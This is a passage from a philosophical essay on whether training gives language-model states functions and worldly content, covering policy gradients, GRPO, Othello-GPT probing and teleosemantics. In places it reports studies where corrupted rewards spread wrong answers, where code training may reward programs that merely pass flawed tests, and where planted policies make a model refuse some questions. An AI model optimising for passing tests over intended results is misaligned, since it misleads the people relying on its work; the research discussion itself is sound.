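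The proof also gives a reason to doubt Goldstein and Levinstein's argument. It adapts earlier work on particles moving through an energy landscape, replacing the particle's position with the network's weights and the height of the ground with the network's error. A particle that drifts downhill also minimises something, but reaching the bottom isn't its function, and it hasn't malfunctioned if it gets stuck halfway. So a process doesn't create a goal just by minimising something.

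A network in training differs from the particle because its error depends on what it does. The slope that moves its weights depends on how far its answers to particular inputs were from the right ones. Late in training, a weight stays roughly where it is because the network's answers with that weight leave little to correct. The weight's past effects therefore help explain why it persists, which is what Shea's theory requires, however the weight first got its value. Similarly, if biologists found that a useful mutation had not been random, they would hardly conclude that the resulting trait had no function, provided that the trait then lasted because of what it did. The directedness of gradient descent counts against calling it selection, since better-aimed changes leave fewer failures to eliminate, but it doesn't count against saying that training gives rise to functions.

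### Two outputs with different rewards

The comparison with evolution works better if the variants are a network's outputs instead of its weights. A language model assigns a probability to each possible output and then usually draws one at random. One can read these probabilities as shares of a population, an idea that *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls "population-policy equivalence". A policy here is the set of probabilities with which a system produces its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the system gets rewards for its outputs, and training changes its policy to raise the average reward.

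Suppose a network gives one output with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.1. According to the replicator equation, the second output's share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09.

The usual way to train such a network is by policy gradient, which is gradient descent turned round so that it climbs towards higher reward. The network gives each output a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The ordinary policy gradient changes each score at this rate:

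change in an output's score = its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

The second output's score rises at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the first output's falls at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the gap between them widens at 0.18. With two outputs, the second one's probability rises at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.0162, which is less than a fifth of the rate in the replicator equation.

| Rule | Second output's score | First output's score | Rise in second output's probability |
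|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | – | – | 0.09 |
| Natural policy gradient | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary policy gradient | +0.09 | −0.09 | 0.0162 |
| Supervised training towards the second output | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0.162 |

The ordinary policy gradient is slow because an output's probability counts twice, once when the score changes and again when the softmax turns scores into probabilities. A rare output therefore becomes more probable only slowly, even if it is far better than the others. Hennes and colleagues show this effect in a game of matching pennies, where a player wins by choosing the same side of the coin as an opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then, the ordinary policy gradient had made tails so improbable that the player was slow to switch to it. A useless third option, forfeiting the round, made the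 delay much worse.

The natural policy gradient removes the extra factor. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than the scores. Each score then changes by the output's reward minus the average reward, and the result is exactly the replicator equation. The match requires that training can adjust each output's score independently. In a large network the outputs share weights, so raising one score also changes others. Hennes and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses the natural gradient only for the step from scores to probabilities and the ordinary gradient everywhere else, because the full calculation takes a great deal of computation for a large network.

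Which rule matches the replicator equation matters less to the question of functions than one might expect, because the equation describes how shares change but not what makes them change. The sexton with his lanterns could have used dials instead of balls, and the probabilities would have changed in the same way without anything being copied. A population of moths would still be undergoing selection if rare colours spread more slowly than the equation predicts.

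### Why reinforcement learning looks more like selection

In supervised training, the data contain the right output for each input. If the second output is the right one, and training uses the usual error measure for such tasks, its probability rises at 0.162, ten times as fast as under the ordinary policy gradient. This is because reinforcement learning can reward the second output only when the network produces it, which happens one time in ten, whereas in supervised training the data supply it every time.

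Nothing in supervised training corresponds to trying a variant and seeing how it does. When a language model learns to predict text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next. The model doesn't have to produce any word itself. This is more like learning from testimony, which Kingsbury said was definitely not selection, than like a pigeon's trial and error.

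Group relative policy optimisation, a kind of reinforcement learning that many developers now use, comes closer to selection. The model produces several answers to the same question, and a program or another model scores them. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by how widely the scores vary. It then changes the weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. As *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, if all of the answers succeed or all of them fail, the scores produce no change, and the only remaining effect comes from a term that keeps the model near an earlier version of itself. Natural selection also has no effect when all variants reproduce equally well.

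Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude that this method "is like a natural selection". The likeness is looser than that, because in their equation for right and wrong answers the rate of change depends on the square of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a wrong answer. But they find that this kind of training can only spread answers the model already gives some of the time. If the probability of a right answer is zero, it stays at zero, just as natural selection can't spread a kind of moth that no mutation has produced.

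They also worked out what happens when the scoring is unreliable, as it often is when a program checks computer code with too few tests. The outcome depends on one number:

J = share of right answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass.

If J is above zero, right answers eventually take over, and noise in the scoring only slows this down. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python code using deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as predicted. The training therefore spreads whichever answers the scoring favors, right or wrong. If such training gives outputs a function, that function depends on what the scoring actually rewarded, even if its designers meant to reward something else.

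One of Kingsbury's difficulties remains, which is that a model's later answers don't descend from its earlier ones. They all come from the same weights, as the pigeon's pecks may all come from a lasting state of the pigeon. The case for counting reinforcement learning in a network as selection is therefore about as strong as it is for operant conditioning.

### Policies that compete inside one model

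Whole ways of behaving might be the variants that training selects among, if outputs are not. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small language model to behave in two different ways. They used 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice questions, with each question labelled A or B. Half of the answers began with "I am Alice" and were correct for questions labelled A but were refusals for those labelled B. The other half began with "I am Bob" and did the reverse. After training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

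They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. When they trained the model on B questions instead, it came to favour Bob. They found the same pattern in other models, including one 27 times as large, and when one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

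The selected-effects theory fits this result well. Alice's correct answers to A questions were rewarded, and Alice's refusals of B questions spread with them without being rewarded. The refusals are like the thumping of the heart, an effect that became common because it accompanied a useful one. We can therefore say that the Alice policy is for answering A questions and not for refusing B questions. Its present behaviour alone would not establish this.

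Still, nothing multiplied here. The weights may store the Alice policy only once, and training may have changed only how often the model uses it. The weights may also still store the Bob policy, in which case the Alice policy has not outlasted it in Garson's strict sense. The Bob policy would then be like a synapse that pain has weakened but not removed. The model's disposition to answer as Alice has persisted, though, because of the rewards.

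A policy can also win because it was more common at the start, rather than because it got better results. For a simplified model with fixed policies, Barzdukas and colleagues proved that policies with less than the highest reward fade away. Among those that share the highest reward, the ones that were more common at the start pull further ahead, whereas under the replicator equation equally successful variants would keep the same ratio. Rad and colleagues found a similar effect among correct ways of solving a problem, where the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. The winner's rewards explain why it beat the worse policies, but only its head start explains why it beat the equally good ones. If all of its rivals had been equally good, a theory that requires a trait to have done better than its rivals would give us a reason to deny the winner a function.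 It seems more reasonable to say that it has one anyway, as Buller says of inherited traits that never had rivals.

The experiment's main limitation is that the experimenters put both policies into the model themselves, and they don't expect it to resemble natural failures closely. There is some evidence that rival methods can also arise without being planted. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2023 study of a network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised the examples and later used a general method that places the numbers on a circle. If the circuits behind the two methods competed, the error on the training examples can't fully explain the outcome, because the memorised answers already fit those examples. Something else, such as the penalty on large weights that developers often add to the error, must have favoured the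 general method. In that case, the winning circuit would have succeeded partly because it needed smaller weights, and not only because its answers were right.

### Developers as breeders

Developers also carry out a more familiar kind of selection around each run of gradient descent. They try many designs and settings, and they save versions of a network during training. They test these versions, discard most of them, copy the best onto many machines, and often build the next network from it. This process has the population and copying that gradient descent lacks, and because people do the choosing, it is artificial selection in the ordinary sense.

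Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that such choices select AI systems at least as much as people select other artefacts. Philosophers dispute how far this selection gives artefacts their functions. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, holds that an artefact's function depends both on people's intentions and on its reproduction. The blog post *Selection is Inescapable* reports Dong and Piccinini's objection to relying on selection alone, which is that new artefacts clearly have functions although nothing has selected them. The objection applies to a design that developers try for the first time, but less to the version they release, which they have usually chosen over other saved versions.

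Developers choose whole networks, though, and the question is whether their choice gives functions to single inner states. Developers can favour a state without knowing about it, just as a breeder who keeps the tamest puppies also favours whatever in their brains makes them tame. But the candidates must differ in that state, and the difference must affect which one developers choose. If all 20 saved versions of a network recognise mushrooms using the same state, choosing among them can't favour that state. Choosing a version also keeps all of its billions of weights, most of which may have had nothing to do with its better score.

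Gradient descent is much more precise, because the gradient has a separate entry for every weight. Natural selection cannot assess each part of an animal separately. It favours or eliminates a gene only through the gene's effects on whole animals, which carry many other genes. So although gradient descent is less like selection than developers' choices are, it is better able to give functions to inner states.

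Preference tuning combines selection between variants with gradient-based learning. People compare pairs of answers, and the gradient then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give answers like those they preferred. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this process selects inner states because they help to produce the preferred answers. Papineau thinks original content must come from a blind process, so he might object that a process with human judges isn't blind. But the judges choose only between answers and don't need to think about the model's inner states, so they don't assign content to those states as a mapmaker assigns content to blue ink.

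Inner states might also get their functions from what people use the whole system for. In 2024 Hurshman argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) answers this with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but the minerals still had the function of forming the plates, since that is how they contributed to what the concrete was for. Likewise, a part of a network would have the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to the system's job. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its job, even if it was trained to predict text.

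The example doesn't count against selection, because Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe where their harbours lasted, and so favoured the minerals without knowing it. Unlike a selection theory, the proposal makes the history of a network's training irrelevant. This suits researchers who want to know how a model does its present job, but it makes malfunction hard to explain. If a part has a function only because it contributes to the system's job in a certain way, a part that stops contributing no longer has a function to fail at. According to the paper, a malfunctioning part fails to make its "characteristic contribution". But something has to determine which contribution is characteristic, and the obvious candidate is what the part did in the past.

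## What training on text makes a model's inner states about

Even if training gives a language model's inner states functions, whether by selection or through feedback alone, it is unclear what those functions are. A state that becomes active when a chatbot deals with Poland's capital might have the function of tracking the city, or only the word "Warsaw". Because language models learn from text, it is natural to suspect that their states are about text too.

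Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of these states are about the world. In the 2026 version of their paper, they say that such a state must carry information about something in the world and must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They don't claim that a system with such states has a mind or understands anything.

### Two conditions and two stages of training

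The condition about information is easy to meet, since most effects carry information about their causes. A language model's inner states can carry information about fire because many of the people who wrote its training text have been near one. This link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the world affects even the word order of text, since people tend to report events in the order in which they happened, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici".

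Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often write about things that are absent, long gone or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a problem for the idea that a model's state could indicate the presence of a coconut. It is less of a problem for the idea that a state could carry the information that coconuts grow on trees, because that fact affects what people write wherever they are.

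The condition about history is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and success at this depends only on the text. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a situation correctly. If training gives a model such a function, success at it depends on the world outside the text.

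Their main argument imagines a form of post-training, preference tuning, in which the judges always prefer the answer with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Suppose one of the model's states carries information about where a certain river rises, which helps the model answer questions about the river correctly. Training keeps the state because the answers are true, and whether they are true depends on the river. The state therefore acquires the function of carrying information about the river, and it misrepresents the river if it leads to a false answer. On this account, a chatbot that often makes things up can still have states that are about the world.

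Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference tuning is a fairly marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model's states are about anything. A model's impressive abilities come mostly from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content. They accept a surprising consequence of their view. If a model went through pre-training alone and happened to end up with exactly the weights of a fully trained one, its states would lack any content that the fully trained model's states owe to preference tuning.

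That reply seems fair, but Grindrod's point about how little preference tuning changes can be put another way. Pre-training may already have built the state that carries information about the river. If so, preference tuning gives the state a function only if the tuning helps explain why the state still does what it does. This is plausible if the tuning strengthened the state's influence on the model's answers, but less plausible if the state would have had the same influence anyway.

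Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pre-training alone can be enough, though in a later blog post they describe this argument as more tentative. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations. A model could memorise a great many sentences, but it takes fewer resources to track the situation and work out the likely words from that. They expect training to favour tracking, because predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. States that track the situation would then persist because tracking it leads to good predictions. They think this is most likely in narrow domains with strict rules, and their main example is a board game.

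### A model that keeps track of a board

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player who puts down a disc turns over any opposing discs that lie in a straight line between it and another of their discs. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. Each record was a string of moves such as "C5". The model was never given the rules or shown a board, so it had to learn even that some squares are next to each other. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. After training on the random games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the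 time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test whether it had just memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and retrained the model. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The researchers then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of the squares. More complex probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained model.

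A probe can show that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore changed the activations until the probe classified, for example, a white disc as black. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no series of legal moves could produce that board.

One worry, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises, is that a complex probe might work out the board for itself instead of finding it in the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed it. They found that the model does not simply encode squares as black or white. It encodes them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Once they looked for these categories, a linear probe was right about up to 99.6 per cent of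 the squares. They could then alter the board by simple addition:

new activations = old activations + a × (direction for "mine").

Here *a* sets the size of the change, and the direction is the pattern of activity that the probe associates with "mine". The model's predicted moves contained an average of 2.72 errors before an edit and 0.10 after it, measured against the legal moves on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

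These experiments give the argument from pre-training good support within the game. The model has states that carry information about the position, it uses them to predict moves, and successful predictions explain why training kept them. From about the middle of the game, however, the model often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses shortcuts when few empty squares remain. But changing the model's representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so it still uses that representation to some extent.

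It is less clear what the states are about. Nobody played the 20 million random games, so the model had no physical discs to learn about. The position in each game followed entirely from the moves and the rules. Suppose two people play Othello and one forgets to turn over a disc. If someone types their moves into the model, its states will match the position the rules require, not the discs on the table. The states therefore seem to be about positions as the rules define them. That is more than being about which moves tend to follow which, but it does little to show that a chatbot has states about a city, because no rule lets anyone work out the capital of Poland from the words people have written.

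### Whether "Warsaw" would be a mistake

Williams tests the case of the city by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. The news has not spread, so most people still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a language model that nobody has retrained. The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to produce the most probable next word.

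To decide between these descriptions, Williams uses Shea's idea that a system's tasks depend on which outcomes stabilised its behaviour. Pre-training does not penalise the most probable continuation of a sentence for being false, so a model that has only been pre-trained succeeds when it answers "Warsaw". In fine-tuning with human feedback, people mark answers down for being false, so the truth of the model's answers helps explain why it gives them. Williams concludes that a fine-tuned model can have the task of giving true answers, and by that standard "Warsaw" is a mistake.

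A theory that ignores training would lead to a different conclusion about the pre-trained model. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes such a theory. On this proposal, if people use the model to look up capitals, it fails at its function as soon as a country changes its capital, even though its training never penalised false answers.

A model's overall function does not settle what each of its inner states is about. A pre-trained model might predict words by first working out the facts. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capital and then adjust for the writer's likely mistakes. Or it might rely directly on which country names and city names tend to occur together. Williams suggests that researchers could test this by altering the model's activations so that the relations among them more closely fit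 either the real relation between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words. The two should sometimes differ, since "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". If the model relies on the facts, the first change should improve its performance more. Better performance would mean more probable words for a pre-trained model and more true answers for a fine-tuned one.

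The experiments that Williams reviews do not go that far. In 2024 Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answered questions about capitals partly by adding a vector, or list of numbers, to its activations. When they took the vector from a question about Poland and added it while the model was processing a prompt about China, the model tended to answer "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. This is evidence that the model uses a relation between its states, but that relation could correspond to a relation between words as easily as to one between places.

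Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer with two pre-trained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations that its name produced. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that fitted the city's real location, and asked the models which country the city was in. Pushing them away made the answers much worse, while pushing them closer improved the answers only slightly. The spatial information therefore affects what the models produce.

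Williams notes two limits to this result. The researchers counted true answers, although a model's task in pre-training is to produce probable ones. They also didn't compare their intervention with one that changed how well the activations fitted the statistics of words. The second limit matters more because people often mention neighbouring cities together, so pushing a city's activations away from its real location may also disrupt what the model has learned about which words go together.

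### Words, beliefs and facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the claim that either pre-training or fine-tuning gives models states about the world. It examines what teleosemantics requires of a history of selection and concludes that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their judgements of a model's answers.

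There are now three possible standards for an answer, and Williams's example does not distinguish all of them. Suppose a model's training text most often names Sydney as the capital of Australia, but the people who rate its answers know that the capital is Canberra.

| Standard for an answer | "Warsaw", when the capital has moved to Kraków but the raters haven't heard | "Sydney", when most texts say so but the raters know better |
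|---|---|---|
| It is the most probable continuation | Success | Success |
| It agrees with what the raters believe | Success | Failure |
| It is true | Failure | Failure |

Preference tuning would discourage "Sydney", so it introduces a standard that differs from the statistics of the text. But it would not discourage "Warsaw" if the raters' knowledge were out of date. Coelho Mollo and Millière's judges are supposed to rank answers by truth alone, but they can only rank them by what they believe is true, so the training rewards false answers when the judges' beliefs are false.

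A defender of their argument can reply that the facts still help explain the rewards. Raters mostly believe Warsaw is the capital because it is, and if it were not, they would have rewarded a different answer. A rat's learning is indirect too, since it depends on a dopamine signal, but it is still about food if that is what the reward system evolved to get. Similarly, developers set up the rating system to get true answers. But if we appeal to the developers' purposes to decide that the model's states are about the facts rather than the raters' beliefs, the content of those states depends on what people intended, and it is no longer clear that this content is original.

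The phrase "represent human beliefs" can also mean two things. A model's states could be about people's minds, so that one of them means "the raters think Warsaw is the capital of Poland". Or they could share the content of people's beliefs, so that a state is about Warsaw because the raters' belief is. The table only shows which answers training rewards, so it doesn't directly support either reading. A pupil rewarded for certain answers ends up agreeing with the teacher, but we would normally say that the pupil has learned something about Poland. If a model can acquire content from people in this way, its states may be about the world even though the rewards depended on people's beliefs.

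*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a simpler argument that models represent only text. According to the paper, language models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", so if they have any implicit beliefs, these are about the statistical relations between tokens. The premise fits pre-training and fine-tuning on example answers written by people. It fits reinforcement learning poorly, because reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and need not compare them with any given text. The conclusion doesn't follow even for pre-training, since Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves but its inner states track board positions.

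Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, proposes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed. This describes the combined effect of the training data and the raters' choices well. But Ruyant is asking what the whole model represents, in the way a scientist's model represents something, and the language model's inner states could be about other things. For example, a machine that produces a certain style of map might do so using inner states that track coastlines.

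### Whether statistics are the better explanation

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that language models work with meanings. In her view, a system understands meaning only if the contents of its states explain what it does. She defends the Statistical Hypothesis, on which models produce sensible text because they respond to how words occur together. People use words meaningfully, so these patterns are closely correlated with meanings, and a system that responds only to the patterns will still look as if it understands. Titus prefers this explanation because it is simpler.

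One of Titus's examples concerns an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They tended to judge it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia found that simple language models produced the same ranking when he compared their vectors for the descriptions. He took this as evidence that similar processes underlie human judgement. Titus answers that texts mention feminism together with words like those in Linda's description, so the result does not require any state that represents what it is to be a feminist.

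This explanation seems right for those models, which only learned which words occur near one another. Othello-GPT is harder to explain this way. When researchers change its activations but keep the input moves the same, its predictions change to fit another board. If the board itself is described as a compact summary of statistics about moves, the Statistical Hypothesis is no longer an alternative to the claim that the model tracks the board, because the model captures the statistics by tracking the board. Titus could still say that nobody has found comparable evidence for most of what chatbots talk about. Much like Williams, she asks for an experiment that compares the two explanations directly, and the work on cities did not provide one.

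She also doubts that fine-tuning gave the first version of ChatGPT states that respond to truth. OpenAI had reported that an earlier model trained in a similar way, InstructGPT, was about twice as truthful as GPT-3 on one test. Titus notes that nearly all of the improvement came from replacing false answers with ones such as "I have no comment". If so, the training may have taught the model when to avoid answering, instead of strengthening states that track the facts. This is a good reason to be careful with the argument from post-training, because training meant to reward truth may reward something else. But the evidence comes from one early system, and later models could differ.

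Titus quotes OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT still made mistakes because there was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning. Raters' opinions were the closest thing to one.

### Whether the connection to the world is borrowed

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, would say that a language model borrows its connection to the world from its raters, even if they never make a mistake. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, so the animal whose states have content is also the one that suffers when they are wrong. A rater judges the model's text using what she knows from encountering things like dogs and fires, but the model receives only a score. Cojocariu grants that training is a kind of selection, but he thinks it selects for text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world, which does not put the model in contact with it.

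Cojocariu adds that a fly controls the frog's signal from moment to moment, so the signal stops when the fly goes away. The fires that people have written about don't control a language model's states in this way. To illustrate the difference, he imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model from Earth. Their language changes as they get used to weaker gravity and a lethal vacuum outside the door, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. He compares the model to a map of Earth taken to Mars.

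But a map of Earth is still about Earth after someone takes it to Mars. The advice to step outside is dangerously wrong because the model has not learned about its new surroundings, and a settler who had just woken up after the journey might give the same advice. The example shows that the model cannot update its states by itself, but those states could still have been about air. Requiring control from moment to moment also seems too strict, since people can think about Napoleon, who has no such influence on them. Many systems now combine a language model with tools for looking things up, which would let current facts affect their answers.

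The point about borrowed standards is stronger, but it conflates having a borrowed standard with having no direct contact with the world. A dog that learns to detect explosives also gets its standard from someone else. The trainer decides which smells earn a reward, and without the reward the dog would gain nothing from finding explosives. Its states can still be about a smell, because it smells the explosives itself and the rewards depend on whether they are there. A text-only model lacks both this kind of contact and a standard of its own, and Cojocariu's argument seems to depend more on the lack of contact.

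Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that a model's dependence on people explains how its states came to be about the world, and that the states can be about the world despite this dependence. Their reply is enough if content can pass from one system to another through text, which Cojocariu denies. He thinks that a child can use "dog" to refer to dogs only because she already has experience of them, and that skill with words cannot replace this experience. His claim is about experience as much as about functions, and someone who accepts a theory like Shea's has no obvious reason to accept it.

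### Running code and checking proofs

Some training no longer relies on raters. When a model learns to write programs, a computer can run each program and reward the model if it passes a set of tests. Suppose the model has a state that carries information about how many times a loop will repeat. If the state leads the model to write programs that work, training keeps the state because of what happened when the programs ran. No one's opinion of the programs affects the reward, so the model is rewarded for a program that passes even if an experienced programmer was sure it would fail.

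This kind of training therefore largely avoids the objection that fine-tuned states represent human beliefs, but only for the behaviour of programs. People's expectations still affect it through the tests, because someone has to decide what result counts as passing, and a bad test can reward a bad program. The experiment by Rad and colleagues with corrupted rewards illustrates that training makes whatever the scoring favours more common. A state's function may therefore be to produce programs that pass the tests, whether or not they do what anyone wanted.

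Training on proofs makes a model's rewards depend less on human opinion, but also less on the world outside the text. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Its verdict depends only on the symbols and the rules, not on who wrote the proof or how surprising the result is, so a model that learns from its verdicts has a clear standard for success. But a state that helps the model find valid proofs could be about numbers, or only about which strings of symbols the rules allow, and the rewards would be the same either way. Othello-GPT's positions raised the same question. Running a program is at least an event outside the text, and if the program reads a thermometer, its result also depends on the weather.

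Neither method gives a model a state about Poland's capital. A model that has learned from running code may have states about loops, while only text and raters may have shaped its answers about Warsaw. An argument that a model's states are about something has to be made separately for each subject, based on what training on that subject rewarded.

### Agents and robots

A model working on a program may run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again, and get a reward only if the final version works. What it does at one step affects what it encounters at the next. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that this kind of interaction makes a system a minimal agent. Reinforcement learning shapes a system's outputs according to how well they lead to reward over a series of interactions, so the outputs have the goal of bringing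 about that reward. In supervised learning, a system's outputs don't affect what it encounters later, so Butlin does not count systems trained only in this way as agents.

As with the random network and the trained one, the two kinds of training could produce the same weights, but Butlin's distinction would still identify a real difference in what explains the systems' behaviour. One model might fix bugs because its own fixes led to working programs during training, while another might fix them because it learned to predict what programmers type, in training that never depended on whether a program worked.

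An agent may not have states about the wider world, since a system could learn by reinforcement to win a game that exists only on a computer. It is also not obvious that preference tuning makes a chatbot an agent in Butlin's sense, because there is hardly any interaction if the model gives one answer and gets one score.

Robots both act on the world and have contact with it, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that having a camera or a body is enough to give a model states about the world. For example, CLIP learned to match images with captions and was rewarded only for correct matches, and they doubt that this gave it states about what the images show. Attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its instructions doesn't help either if the language model's own states stay the same. In their blog post they are more hopeful about recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and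 Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of movements. They think training keeps some of these systems' states because those states help the robot choose actions that have the right effects on its surroundings.

How far that is true depends on what the training rewards. If a robot learns only to reproduce recorded movements, success means matching the recording, even if the robot drops the cup. This case resembles pre-training on text. If the reward depends on whether the cup ends up on the shelf, a state that carries information about the cup's position persists because it helped put the cup there. The robot's own camera responds to the cup, and its own movements succeed or fail, so neither its contact with the cup nor its success comes from a human rater.

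Cojocariu could still object that errors must matter to the system itself, and dropping cups does not matter to a robot the way going hungry matters to a frog. Shea does not require this when content comes from learning, since he attributes content even to the rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain.

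## Meaning taken over from human language

The past might fix meaning through the history of a word as well as through the function of a state. People who say "Aristotle" refer to a man none of them has met, and most of them have never had any feedback that depended on him. In the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke proposed that they refer to him because their use of the name descends from earlier uses that go back to Aristotle.

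Kripke argued against the idea that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker has in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the problem with a logic student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but in fact Gödel proved it. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, whereas the description view implies that he says something true about Gödel.

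On Kripke's account, a name begins with what he called a baptism, as when parents name a baby. They talk about the baby to their friends, the friends talk to others, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker must intend to use the name for whoever the person they learned it from used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Kripke called his account a picture rather than a theory, and he knew of exceptions such as "Santa Claus", which goes back to a real saint but no longer refers to him.

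This account fits Kingsbury's belief that Paris is the capital of France, which is a problem for the view that learning is selection. Her belief can be about Paris because she learned the name from people whose use of it traces back to the city.

### Elms and arthritis

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, and everything they know about one may be equally true of the other. Yet they are wrong if they call an elm a beech. Putnam argued that this is because their word "beech" refers to whatever trees experts call beeches.

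In 1979 Tyler Burge extended this to thoughts. A man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so his belief is false, and he will accept his doctor's correction. Suppose he had lived the same life, with the same body, among people who used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His belief would have been about that wider range, and it would have been true. Burge concluded that what people think depends partly on how others in their community use words, a view now called social externalism.

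Before he visits the doctor, the man's rewards and corrections could be the same in both communities. So if Burge is right, a theory based only on what has happened to the learner leaves out something that helps to determine content.

### Whether a model's words belong to the chain

Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence about Peano. The ants have said nothing, even though Luke said something false with the same words. People who doubt that language models produce meaningful sentences tend to compare the models to the ants, because a model trained on text receives only strings of symbols, and the shape of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote these strings while using "Peano" to refer to Peano, and that Luke's only connection to Peano was also through other people's use of the name.

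Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen that shows text and sends his messages. If he learned to write normally, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. This is a good reason to think that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably has intentions, so his case doesn't show that a system without them could refer. They also leave open whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense.

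*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues this point, citing Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to keep a name's reference. On that view, picking up a word from a community is not enough for a model to use it with the community's meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but only an undemanding kind that a small child has, and they leave open whether models have it.

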